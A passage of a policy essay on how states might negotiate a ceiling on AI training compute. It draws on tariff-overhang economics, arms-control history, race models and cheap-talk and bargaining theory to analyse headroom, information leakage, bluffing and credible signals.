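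More uncertainty increases the overhang. *Tariff Revenue and Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2012) studies governments that are unsure how badly they will need tariff revenue. Suppose a dollar of that revenue will be worth between 0.8 and 2.8 dollars to a government, with every value equally likely. By the paper's formulas, the government will set its tariff below the best cap 16% of the time. If the range widens to between 0.6 and 3 dollars, which leaves the average at 1.8, the best cap rises and the government will set its tariff below it 25% of the time.

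The headroom rule resembles the tariff models in that a higher limit benefits a government only when the old one would have restricted it. But the tariff models are used to find the limit that is best for all members together, while the headroom rule gives the limit one state would choose for itself. The tariff models show that some slack can be in everyone's interest, which the headroom rule alone does not.

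### What the tariff data show

*Tariff binding and overhang* (Beshkar, Bond and Rho, 2015) tested the theory on the commitments WTO members made. Just after the 1995 agreement, tariffs were below the permitted maximum on 69% of tariff lines (the separate product entries in each country's schedule). The United States, the European Union and Japan had almost no overhang, the gap between the maximum and the tariff actually charged.

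The pattern was still there in 2007. Across the 108 members in the data, the average maximum was 28.9% and the average tariff 8.8%. In the median country, only 5% of tariff lines were at the maximum. Worldwide, however, such lines made up 15% of all lines but covered 51% of imports, so counting lines makes the agreement look looser than it was for trade as a whole.

Importers with more market power accepted lower maximums, as the theory predicts. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in share of a product's world imports lowered the maximum by about 4.4 percentage points, or 15%. Politically unstable countries, which presumably have more reason to value flexibility, had higher maximums and more overhang.

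These are correlations, and a country's share of imports depends partly on its tariffs. Beshkar and colleagues tried to correct for this by using how much a product's varieties differ from one another, which is related to market power but not affected by tariffs. The market-power result remained, and it also held among rich and poor countries separately. It was weaker among the 17 newer members, where its statistical significance depended on the method. The theory also predicts that market power makes no difference where a country always charges its maximum tariff, and they found no significant effect in those cases.

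The tariff data suggest that the states whose actions matter most to others should have the least slack. For a limit on AI training, those would be the states with the largest planned runs. But governments negotiate a separate tariff limit for each country and product, whereas the AI drafts set one limit for everyone. A limit that left a small state plenty of slack could still block the leader's plans, and one high enough to give the leader slack might not restrict anyone else.

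Since then, American tariffs have gone above their agreed maximums, which average 4.8% for farm products and 3.2% for other goods. Opportimes' *ECLAC questions legality of tariff increases in the United States* (2026) reports that the UN's economic commission for Latin America found this for tariffs in 2025. In February 2026 the United States added a 10% surcharge on most imports, due to expire in July unless Congress extended it. According to Freight News' *WTO notifies import surcharges for WTO consultations*, the United States told the WTO that the surcharge exceeded its agreed rates and cited international payment problems as the justification.

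With no overhang, the American government could raise tariffs only by exceeding its commitments. Enough overhang to make the increases legal would have made those commitments worth much less to everyone else for the previous thirty years. If an AI ceiling left almost no headroom, a member whose plans changed might likewise break it.

### Exceptions as a substitute for slack

An agreement can also be flexible by letting a government exceed the limit if it proves it needs to. WTO members can do this through "safeguards", temporary tariffs to protect an industry that imports have seriously injured. The government must first investigate and demonstrate the injury, which is slow and expensive.

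Beshkar and Bond add such an exception to the tariff model. A government can pay a fixed cost to prove how much pressure it is under. If the pressure is strong enough to justify that cost, the government may then charge the tariff that is best for both countries together. When verification is cheaper, exceptions cover more of the extreme cases, so the ordinary maximum no longer has to be high enough for them. This lowers the best maximum or leaves it unchanged, and reduces overhang.

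Some evidence supports this. Kucik and Reinhardt, whom Beshkar and Bond cite, found that countries with laws against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) had lower maximum tariffs. Such laws presumably make it cheaper to prove a case. Pelc found less overhang in sectors that had used exceptions before. However, countries with good legal systems may accept low maximums for other reasons, and members began safeguard cases on only 0.4% of products between 1995 and 2010.

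An AI treaty might allow exceptions for particular runs, such as the safety and medical exemptions in MIRI's draft. If inspectors could easily confirm what a run was for and how large it needed to be, a state would need less headroom for unexpected projects. Checking how many chips a developer used would not be enough, because that shows how large the run was but not whether it was needed.

Licences that do not depend on need might not change the preferred ceiling. Suppose a regulator approved half of all runs above the ceiling at random. A state would gain half as much from a higher ceiling, because half the time it could exceed the old one anyway. Its rival would also use the extra room half as often, so the two effects would cancel. But if the state expected half of its own applications to succeed and all of its rival's to fail, its headroom in the example with q = 0.125 would fall from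 2.4 times to 1.8 times.

### Where the comparison with tariffs fails

The tariffs that WTO members charge on each product are public, in a WTO database that the *Methodology Note for the WTO IMF Tariff Tracker* lists among its sources. Beshkar and colleagues note that governments could easily have lowered every maximum tariff to the rate already in force, and take their not doing so as a sign that they valued flexibility. Training plans are secret, so a gap between an AI ceiling and the largest known run would not support the same conclusion, because a developer might already have scheduled a larger run that the gap was meant to allow.

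The need for room also changes differently for AI training than for tariffs. Pressure for tariffs rises and falls, and many countries still charge less than their maximum rates, even though most of those maximums have hardly changed since 1995. Training runs have grown steadily, so an unchanged AI limit that leaves room now could constrain training within a year.

The most serious difference between tariffs and AI training is that a government can reverse a high tariff when the pressure eases, while a developer can't fully reverse a training run. It can delete the model, but not stolen copies or the knowledge its engineers gained from training it. If the model causes a catastrophe, lowering the limit afterwards will not undo the harm. The tariff models assume that a country can recover from the losses flexibility causes, so the best amount of slack in those models is probably too much for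 AI.

The headroom rule can account for some of this danger. Suppose each unit of training, by either state, lowers both states' payoffs by 0.3 because of the risk of disaster. A state then gains 0.7 from a unit of its own training and loses 1.1 from a unit of its rival's. At q = 0.125, its ideal ceiling falls from 2.4 times its plan to 1.8 times. At q = 0.5, the ceiling falls from 1.2 times the plan to about 0.6, so a government with a close rival would prefer a limit that its own developers would probably exceed.

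## What a proposed limit reveals about a state's plans

If a government proposes a limit slightly above its planned training run, its rivals can estimate the plan by subtracting the likely headroom. The government therefore reveals part of a secret before it has secured a treaty. How much it reveals depends on how well its rivals understand why it wants headroom and on what they already knew.

### From the proposal back to the plan

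Suppose a rival roughly estimates a state's largest planned training run at 26.8 in powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The state then proposes a ceiling of 27.5. The rival assumes that such a state wants a ceiling 0.38 above its plan, or about 2.4 times the plan, give or take about 0.2 in powers of ten. Subtracting 0.38 from the ceiling gives an estimated plan of 27.12.

The rival now has two estimates, 26.8 and 27.12, and should trust the more precise one more. If both errors are normally distributed, the right weight for each estimate is one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which is 4 for the old estimate and 25 for the new one:

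combined estimate = (4 × 26.8 + 25 × 27.12) / (4 + 25) ≈ 27.1

standard deviation = 1 / √(4 + 25) ≈ 0.19

The estimate nearly doubles, from about 6 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The rival's typical error falls from a factor of about 3 to about 1.5.

That is a large gain from one number, but it depends on guessing the headroom well. The right amount varies with how much the state fears its rival and how uncertain it is about its own developers, and outsiders may know neither. If the rival's error about headroom were 0.5 instead of 0.2, its typical error about the plan would fall only to a factor of about 2.3. The rival could also be confidently wrong. For example, a trailing state might fear the leader enough to want a ceiling at 0.56 times its own forecast. If it planned 27.75, it would propose 27.5, and its actual plan would be more than four times the one the rival calculated.

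A leading state's proposal is harder to interpret. If the state does not fear being overtaken, a proposal of 10^30 shows only that it does not plan to go higher. A government that feared a catastrophe might propose a limit below its own plan, and a rival that assumed the limit was set just above the plan would then underestimate the plan. The calculation also works only if the state is not trying to mislead anyone.

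A limit proposed for a long treaty can also show how fast a state expects its training runs to grow. Suppose everyone knows the size of a state's largest run so far, and the state asks for a three-year ceiling 100 times higher. If that ceiling is 2.4 times the largest run it plans, the state must expect its runs to grow about 42-fold over the three years, or 3.5-fold a year. Since the largest runs worldwide have grown about fivefold a year, a rival might conclude that the state expects to be short of chips or money.

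### Round numbers, refusals and exemptions

A state could disguise its plan by proposing only whole powers of ten, as all four published drafts with numbers do. If it rounds up, its ideal ceiling of 27.5 becomes a proposal of 28. The rival then knows only that the ideal ceiling is above 27 and no higher than 28. With headroom of 0.38, the plan could be anywhere from 26.62 to 27.62, a tenfold range.

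The rival can still learn something from the rounded proposal, because it already considered the top of that range unlikely. Its typical error falls to a factor of about 2, so rounding hides only some of the information in the exact proposal.

| What the rival observes | Its estimate of the plan | Its typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8 | A factor of 3.2 |
| An exact proposal of 27.5 | 27.1 | A factor of 1.5 |
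| A proposal rounded up to 28 | 27.0 | A factor of 2.0 |
| A refusal of 27 | 27.3 | A factor of 1.9 |
| A refusal of 27, then acceptance of 27.5 | 27.2 | A factor of 1.4 |

The last two rows assume that a government refuses any ceiling below its plan and accepts any ceiling above it. A rival can then learn about the plan without knowing anything about headroom, by suggesting one number, watching the reaction and suggesting another. It can learn more from two answers than it did from the exact proposal, so it has a reason to suggest ceilings it does not want.

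Real refusals are more ambiguous. A trailing state might refuse a limit of 28 because it would not constrain the leader enough, or accept a limit below its own plan because it prefers that to having no treaty. The rival could not draw any conclusion from a refusal until it saw whether the counterproposal was higher or lower.

Requests for exemptions can reveal a state's plans more specifically than the ceiling it proposes. A state that asks to exempt a medical model above the ceiling discloses that it has such a project and roughly how large it is. If it asks for the treaty to start in July instead of January, the other side might suspect that a large training run is due to finish in the spring. MIRI's draft treaty would require a two-thirds vote of the executive council to approve an exemption, so a state would have to justify its project to a body that might include its rivals.

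### What outsiders can already see

Governments can learn something about each other's plans by following chip purchases, power supplies and investment announcements, and by looking for new data centres in satellite images. These sources show how much computing capacity a country has, or soon will have, but not how much of it will go into one training run.

Suppose satellite images show a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, the whole site could do a training run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If its owner used a quarter of the chips for 30 days and rented out the rest, the run would be about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirteenth of the size. The building would look much the same from above in both cases. An outsider would also struggle to learn when the run would start, or whether the owner planned to combine the site with another.

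Public evidence about China has the same limitation. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times quoted Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, as saying that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had been open about their shortage of computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed to a shortage of money too, putting OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion, against about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies. Both shortages suggest smaller training runs, but a government could still concentrate scarce chips on one project.

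Sheehan also described a suspicion among American experts that China's stated focus on practical applications might conceal a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders the newspaper spoke to doubted this. But the suspicion would probably grow if Beijing asked for a training limit far above what its known data centres could reach, even if Chinese negotiators only wanted room to grow during a long treaty.

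### How a rival could use the information

The clearest example of a leak in talks over a numerical limit comes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the main naval powers negotiated how much total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, each could have. Japan wanted seven tons for every ten allowed to the United States. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a profile of the American codebreaker, describes a telegram of 28 November 1921 in which Tokyo authorised its delegates, if pressed, to accept six tons for every ten, as part of a 5-5-3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan.

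Yardley's secret office in New York had decoded and translated the message by 2 December. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes kept pressing, and about a week later Japan accepted the lower ratio, which gave it a seventh less tonnage than it had asked for. Yardley later compared the American position to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hole card.

The profile includes a warning that it may be only 80% true, and Hughes might have held out for the same ratio without the telegram. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), a more cautious account, describes the decoded messages as varying in importance. Some arrived after newspapers had already covered the same things, though even these helped confirm or refute press reports. NSA still concludes that the messages helped American negotiators bring Japan down to its minimum position.

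Hughes learned the least that Japan would accept, which is more useful in bargaining than knowing what it planned to build. The two can be far apart. In the two-state model with d = 0.8, B's ideal ceiling is 26, but it would accept 24 rather than have no treaty. An opponent that wanted a low ceiling could hold out for 24 if it knew this. But to work it out, the opponent would need to know both what B planned and how much B feared its rival, and it could not learn both from a single proposal.

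The information could also affect how the states behave if the talks fail. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states racing to build a dangerous technology. They extend Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team gives up safety for speed, by letting luck affect who wins. They compare races in which the states know neither state's capabilities, only their own, or both states'.

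When both capabilities are known, states that discover a wide gap compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning, but states that discover a narrow gap cut back on safety. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster is 1 minus the ratio of the gap to the level of enmity, or zero if the gap is larger than the enmity. The gap is in the same units as safety, so a gap of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 means a 90% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.45 means 50%.

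Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead matters. In one set of calculations, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy only when a lead of 0.1 gave a state more than about a 65% chance of winning. When luck mattered more, public knowledge was safer. States that did not know their own capability never took more risk, on average, than states that knew only their own.

A ceiling proposal could therefore calm a race or intensify it. In the example at the start, the rival nearly doubled its estimate of the state's plan. If the rival had thought it was comfortably ahead, it might now hurry. A low proposal could reassure rivals that had overestimated the state's plan.

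This conclusion is not settled. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Stafford and colleagues (2021) modelled races between bitter enemies and found the opposite, that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. The historical cases in the Emery-Xu paper also illustrate the conclusion but do not test it. The paper attributes the start of the space race to the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The Eisenhower administration had given its own satellite programme little priority until then, and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, whose secret nuclear programme did not set off a race. They classify South Africa as close to a capable leader, which is odd because it assembled its first bomb more than thirty years after the United States.

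Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a race in which each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did, provided the risk of disaster is high enough. If the firms cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping the others will give up first.

### Openness that helps a treaty but exposes a state

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often fail to limit weapons because checking compliance reveals too much. A state must let the other side see enough to be sure it is not cheating, but not so much that the other side gains an advantage in an arms race or a war. In their model, the two sides can always reach a deal if openness creates no military risk, however tempting it is to cheat, but when openness is dangerous enough, no amount of it is acceptable to both.

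Negotiators between the world wars agreed on limits for large warships but not for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and nobody could check their output without inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The Admiralty wanted to keep the shortage secret, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it. The evidence here is strong because the fear is explicit in British cabinet papers.

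A large data centre for AI training is as hard to hide as a battleship, but its use can change as quickly as an aircraft factory's output. Which of the two AI training resembles more depends partly on how high the ceiling is. Small sites could break a low ceiling, so inspectors would have to examine more facilities, where they might learn about unrelated commercial or military work.

Coe and Vaynman focus mainly on monitoring under an agreement, but they also point out that others can infer undisclosed information from a state's voluntary reports. Proposing a limit creates the same risk earlier, before the state has received anything in return.

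Some former American officials say openly that one benefit of talking to China is information. At an event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, once the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue was how Washington could see where China was going with AI and where it was succeeding or failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was defending dialogue in general, and neither she nor the other officials were discussing a training limit.

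Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". At the first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. If this American account of Chinese thinking is right, Beijing might assume that Washington had set its proposed ceiling to hold China back, and so learn little from it about American plans.

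### Ways to reveal less

Rounding a proposed limit is the simplest way for a state to hide its plans, but it can leave the state with a much looser limit than it wants. A state that wants 10^27.5 FLOP and proposes 10^28 is asking for a limit about three times higher, which gives its rival the same extra room. This hardly matters to a leading state with a slow rival, but it matters more to a trailing state that fears the leader.

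The states could instead send sealed numbers to a mediator, who would announce only the resulting ceiling. With two states, that ceiling might still reveal each state's number to the other. If the mediator averages the exponents and announces 27, a state that submitted 26.5 knows that the other submitted 27.5. If the mediator announces the lower number, the state that submitted the higher one learns the other's number, while the other learns only that its own was lower. A mediator could reveal less by asking each state for a range of acceptable ceilings and saying only whether the ranges overlap.

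Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it is complying, but this works only if both sides trust the inspectors. Their account of Iraq gives states a reason not to, because the CIA penetrated international inspection teams there in the 1990s and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. No third party could have protected Japan's secret in 1921, because it leaked from the government's own telegram to its delegates.

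Joint proposals make it harder to attribute a number to one government. Suppose two allies with independent plans propose the average of their ideal ceilings, and the rival has the same initial expectation about each. If the proposal is again 27.5, the rival's typical error about either ally's plan falls only to a factor of about 2.5, whereas a single state's exact proposal would reduce it to 1.5. But the allies have to tell each other what they want, and the protection is weaker if one of them is much larger. Other governments would probably treat a number from the United States and several small partners as an American number.

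Confidential declarations are better suited to the period after a treaty takes effect. MIRI's draft would require each government to send an international agency a report, including all of the training code, for runs that need advance approval. The agency would keep the reports secret unless it found a violation, and it would log access to the data. Member states would learn less about one another, but the agency would hold secrets that any of their intelligence services would want.

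Inspectors can sometimes check a limit without learning much else. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles leaving without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, this change and a new Soviet view that inspections would do little military harm made the 1987 treaty possible. An equivalent for AI would have to confirm that a training run was below the limit without disclosing its exact size or the developer's methods.

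Even the planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents, which needs far less information than a training limit would, faces this difficulty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well they protect sensitive information.

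## Overstating and understating planned training

If a state is bluffing, a rival that infers its planned training run from the limit it proposes will get the wrong answer. Governments know that others will try this, so they may propose a misleading limit or lie about the plan itself. A state might gain by overstating or understating its plans, depending on what it wants from the talks.

### Reasons to lie in each direction

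If negotiators want a ceiling that leaves existing plans alone, a state can get a higher ceiling by overstating its plan. Overstating can also make a concession look larger than it is. Suppose a state plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP, claims to plan one of 10^28 and then accepts a ceiling of 10^27. It gives up nothing, but it can say it has cut its largest run by 90% and ask for something in return, such as looser export controls on chips.

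A leading state might also exaggerate its lead to discourage a rival, since states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model compete less when the gap is wide. A trailing state that exaggerated its progress might only make the leader hurry.

A state might instead understate how large a training run it plans, so as not to alarm anyone. A rival that expects only a small run has less reason to speed up its own research or restrict chip sales.

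A government can also understate its planned training to make it look as if it would lose nothing under a low limit. In the earlier example of a shared danger, a government planned a run of 10^26 FLOP but wanted the treaty to stop everyone at 10^25. If it admits to the plan, the other side may expect it to settle for a limit of 10^26. If it claims to plan only 10^25, it seems to have nothing to gain from a higher limit, so its refusal to compromise is more believable.

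A state may have several of these motives at once. It might want to look ambitious to the people setting the ceiling and harmless to its rival, but in talks between two states the rival helps set the ceiling.

### Why rivals discount free statements

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly for both. Because of the cost, some settlement should exist that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain it would win the whole $100, each demands at least $80 and no division satisfies both. But two rational governments with the same information should agree on their chances, so at least one must know something the other does not. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know.

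Fearon argues that each state has a reason to misrepresent what it knows because it also wants a good deal. It may exaggerate its strength or resolve in order to win concessions or deter future challenges. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would help an enemy prepare, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

In Fearon's model, one state announces what it would fight for, and then another decides how much territory to seize from it. If tough announcements led to smaller seizures, even a weak state would make them. The seizing state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes as much as it would have anyway.

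Fearon's historical cases include failures of both kinds. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, Germany's chancellor was concealing how strongly he supported Austria. Britain may have been slow to give Germany a stronger warning because of this, and by the time it did, it was harder for anyone to back down.

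Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms if Russia had understood how good the Japanese army was. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. A government with a secret training method would have the same difficulty proving that its next model would be powerful.

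The theory cannot predict which negotiations will fail. Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that these conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute leads to war depends partly on chance. Fearon also explains war by states' inability to trust each other to keep an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies his theory to AI, puts more weight on this explanation than on lying.

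States can be more honest about a training limit than about a seizure of territory. Every state in Fearon's model wants to lose as little territory as possible, but a state that plans little training may not want the highest possible limit, because a higher limit would mostly benefit its rivals. States with different plans therefore want different limits, so some of what they say can be credible.

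### When the limit depends on what a state reports

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version of the model that fits a training limit well.

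Suppose a state plans a training run of between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. On a log scale, let 0 stand for 10^26 and 1 for 10^28, with every value in between equally likely. The state knows its plan, but a neutral body has to estimate it from what the state says and set the ceiling at that estimate. The state wants a ceiling 0.1 above its plan, or about 1.6 times as many FLOP, and its loss is the square of the distance between the actual ceiling and the one it wants.

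Exact reports would not be credible. If the body believed every number, a state planning 0.5 would report 0.6. If the body then learned to subtract 0.1, the state would report 0.7.

The state can still credibly say whether its plan is "small" (below 0.3) or "large" (above 0.3). The body then sets the ceiling at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for a small plan and 0.65 for a large one. In FLOP, the dividing line is about 4 × 10^26 and the two ceilings are about 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27.

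A state planning 0.3 wants a ceiling of 0.4. The two possible ceilings, 0.15 and 0.65, are each 0.25 away from that, so the state is indifferent between them. A state planning 0.2 wants 0.3 and prefers 0.15 to 0.65, so it truthfully says "small". A state planning 0.4 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "large".

The state cannot have three credible messages. A state whose plan falls on the line between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, which requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the extra room the state wants. Here the state wants 0.1 more than its plan, so the difference is 0.4. Two ranges can have widths of 0.3 and 0.7, but three would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the total of 1. If the state wants 0.25 more than its plan, the second range alone would have to be at least 1 wide,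 so the body learns nothing from anything the state says.

| Extra room the state wants | Ceiling it wants, as a multiple of its plan | Most messages that can be credible | Body's typical error about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Any number | None |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 3 | A factor of 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2 | A factor of 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2 | A factor of 3.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 3.2 or more | 1, which says nothing | A factor of 3.8 |

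The table shows the most that talk can achieve. In any such game, the body might instead ignore everything the state says, which would leave the state no reason to say anything informative.

The state itself is worse off for being able to lie. If it had to be honest, the ceiling would always be 0.1 below the level it wants, for an average loss of 0.01. When it can lie, it has only two credible messages, and its average loss is about 0.04. A government that expects its rivals to discount its claims might therefore welcome inspections that force it to tell the truth, if they did not reveal too much else.

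Whether a state can credibly report its plans depends on how much extra room it wants relative to the body's uncertainty about those plans. Its reports carry no credible information once the extra room exceeds a quarter of the range of possible plans, with both measured in powers of ten. If satellite images narrowed that range from a hundredfold to tenfold, a state that wanted a limit 1.8 times its plan could no longer say anything credible. The body would need the state's help less, but it could also learn less by asking.

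A state that wants a ceiling below its own forecast would instead understate its plan. The trailing state that wanted a ceiling at 0.56 times its forecast, because it feared the leader, wants a ceiling about 0.125 below its plan on this scale. The dividing line then moves up to 0.75. The body would believe the state if it said its plan was above that line, but would learn much less if it said its plan was below.

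Honest reporting is easier to sustain when only a few widely spaced plans are possible. Suppose the plan must be 0, 0.5 or 1, perhaps because it depends on which data centres a developer finishes in time. A state planning 0.5 wants a ceiling of 0.6, but the only larger plan it could claim would produce a ceiling of 1, which is 0.4 too high. An honest report would produce a ceiling of 0.5, which is only 0.1 too low.

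Talks about several issues can also be more informative. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the customer buys. The seller can credibly say which product is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a state that wants both a high ceiling and generous medical exemptions could credibly say which it needs more, because a stronger claim for one weakens its claim for the other. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because if the seller slightly preferred to sell one product, its advice might reflect that preference rather than which product is better.

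These results also depend on how the body chooses the ceiling. Under some voting rules, a state would gain nothing by exaggerating.

### Threats to refuse a treaty

One government, rather than a neutral body, would probably propose the first limit, and the other could refuse it. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) studied this kind of bargaining, with American presidents and Congress in mind. One side has private preferences and speaks first, then the other makes a single proposal, which the first side accepts or vetoes. Matthews found that talk can lead to at most two different proposals, the proposer's favourite and a compromise, and that only the compromise is ever vetoed.

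An invented example shows why. State P's ideal ceiling is 26, again in powers of ten. State R's is equally likely to be 26.2, 26.8, 27.4 or 27.9, and only R knows which. Each state judges a ceiling by its distance from its own ideal, and having no treaty is as bad for both as a ceiling of 28. P proposes a ceiling, and R accepts it if it is no worse for R than having no treaty, and otherwise refuses.

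| R's ideal ceiling | Lowest ceiling R accepts | What R says | What P proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.2 | 24.4 | "We can accept 26" | 26 | Agreement |
| 26.8 | 25.6 | "We will refuse 26" | 26.8 | Agreement |
| 27.4 | 26.8 | "We will refuse 26" | 26.8 | Agreement |
| 27.9 | 27.8 | "We will refuse 26" | 26.8 | Refusal |

In the second row, R is bluffing, because it would accept 26 if P insisted. P knows that a threat may be a bluff but cannot tell which states are serious. Its best response is to offer 26.8, which two of the three threatening states accept.

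R cannot get a third offer by claiming to be especially stubborn. If P believed a claim that R's ideal was 27.9, it would offer 27.8. But a state with an ideal of 27.4 prefers 27.8 to 26.8, so it would make the same claim, and P would have no reason to believe it from either state.

The talk helps even though one of the threats is a bluff. Without the talk, P would do best to propose 26, which half of the possible states would accept. The talk raises the share that reach an agreement to three-quarters and reduces P's average distance from its ideal ceiling from 1.0 to 0.9.

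P could also let R choose from a range. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, shows that this can leave both sides better off than a single proposal. If there is no talk and P lets R choose any ceiling from 26 to 26.8, P's average distance falls from 1.0 to 0.95, and R is better off in the first two rows and no worse off in the others.

A second round of bargaining would give R a reason to back its bluff by refusing an offer. Suppose P first offers 26 and will raise its offer to 26.8 if R refuses and the talks continue. If R's ideal limit is 26.8, it would accept 26 as a final offer, but it does better by refusing as long as the chance that the talks collapse is below two-thirds. P would therefore be wrong to take the refusal as proof that R plans a large run.

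### Training more to protect the next limit

If states renegotiate the limit often, each needs less headroom at the start, but each also has a reason to train more than it wants to. If a state trains far below the limit, the others may conclude that it could manage with a lower one.

Central planners had a similar problem with factories. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses a planner who revises a firm's targets after seeing how much it produces. The firm produces less than it could so that the planner will not demand more next time. A state under a training limit would instead train more than it needs.

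Suppose the parties always set the next ceiling at 2.4 times a state's largest recent run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would lead to a ceiling of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run twice as large would double the ceiling. At MIRI's rough figure of a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, the extra 10^27 FLOP of training would cost about a billion dollars. The state would at least get a better model for its money, but it would also add to the danger the treaty was supposed to reduce.

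Tariff agreements suggest another reason to use the full allowance. *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* (Bagwell 2009) models two governments that agree on a maximum tariff with no outside enforcer. Each keeps to it only because it fears that the other would respond to cheating by raising its own tariffs. As in the other tariff models, each government alone knows how much pressure for protection it faces.

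A government under little pressure would like to charge less than the maximum. But if the pressure never changes, its partner can infer from a low tariff that the government would keep its tariff low even after the agreement collapsed. A partner under strong pressure then has no retaliation to fear, so it cheats. To avoid looking weak, the first government may charge the maximum. Bagwell shows that this can be stable if governments care enough about the future and strong pressure is common enough.

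A state that trained far below an AI training limit might likewise reveal that it could not train much more if the treaty failed. Its rival might then break the limit, expecting little response. But a state with plenty of idle chips could train very little and still retaliate. And a weak state might not need to train more to hide its weakness if inspectors reported only that its runs were below the limit.

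The incentive to hide also depends on how quickly circumstances change. When political pressure shifts, a low tariff today is weaker evidence of how a government would retaliate later, and sufficiently patient governments can set tariffs below the maximum without encouraging cheating. AI plans change quickly, so a small training run this year would be weak evidence of a state's plans for next year.

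Some governments might reveal their position even when they expect a tighter limit to follow. Bagwell also considers two successive agreements. Governments under little pressure charge less than the maximum during the first, and the second then lowers their maximum. All governments, whatever pressure they face, expect to do better with these two agreements than with none. A loose first ceiling on AI training could likewise lead states to reveal their positions, as long as they expected to benefit enough from the second.

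### Claims that cost something to make

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a state with less resolve or ability might not want to send it. He lists building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances among the ways governments try to back up their words. To back up claims about its planned AI training, a government could point to chip orders or power contracts, or invite inspectors into its data centres.

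A state that really plans a large run needs the chips anyway, so ordering them costs it nothing extra. A bluffing state has to pay for chips it does not need, but it may recover most of the money. If it could resell them for 80% of the price, the bluff would cost it the other 20%. If it could rent them out or use them to run existing models, the bluff might cost nothing. An order that the buyer can cancel is even weaker evidence of a planned run.

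A power contract is more convincing evidence of planned training if the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the electricity. Even then, another data centre or a factory might take over the supply. The best evidence would be spending that was useful only for one large training run, such as on fast connections between distant sites, because the developer could not easily recover that money if it never carried out the run.

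Inspectors can reject some claims by counting chips. A run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would need about 2.9 million H100s working at 40% of full speed, and they would draw about 2.9 gigawatts. A state with a tenth of those chips would need nearly three years for the same run. Its claim that it planned to finish the run within a year would not be credible unless it could show how it would get more chips.

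A state that has 2.9 million chips could still be bluffing about its plans. If it planned a run of only 10^27 FLOP but claimed to be planning 10^28, inspectors would confirm that it had the capacity for the larger run, which would help it obtain a higher limit.

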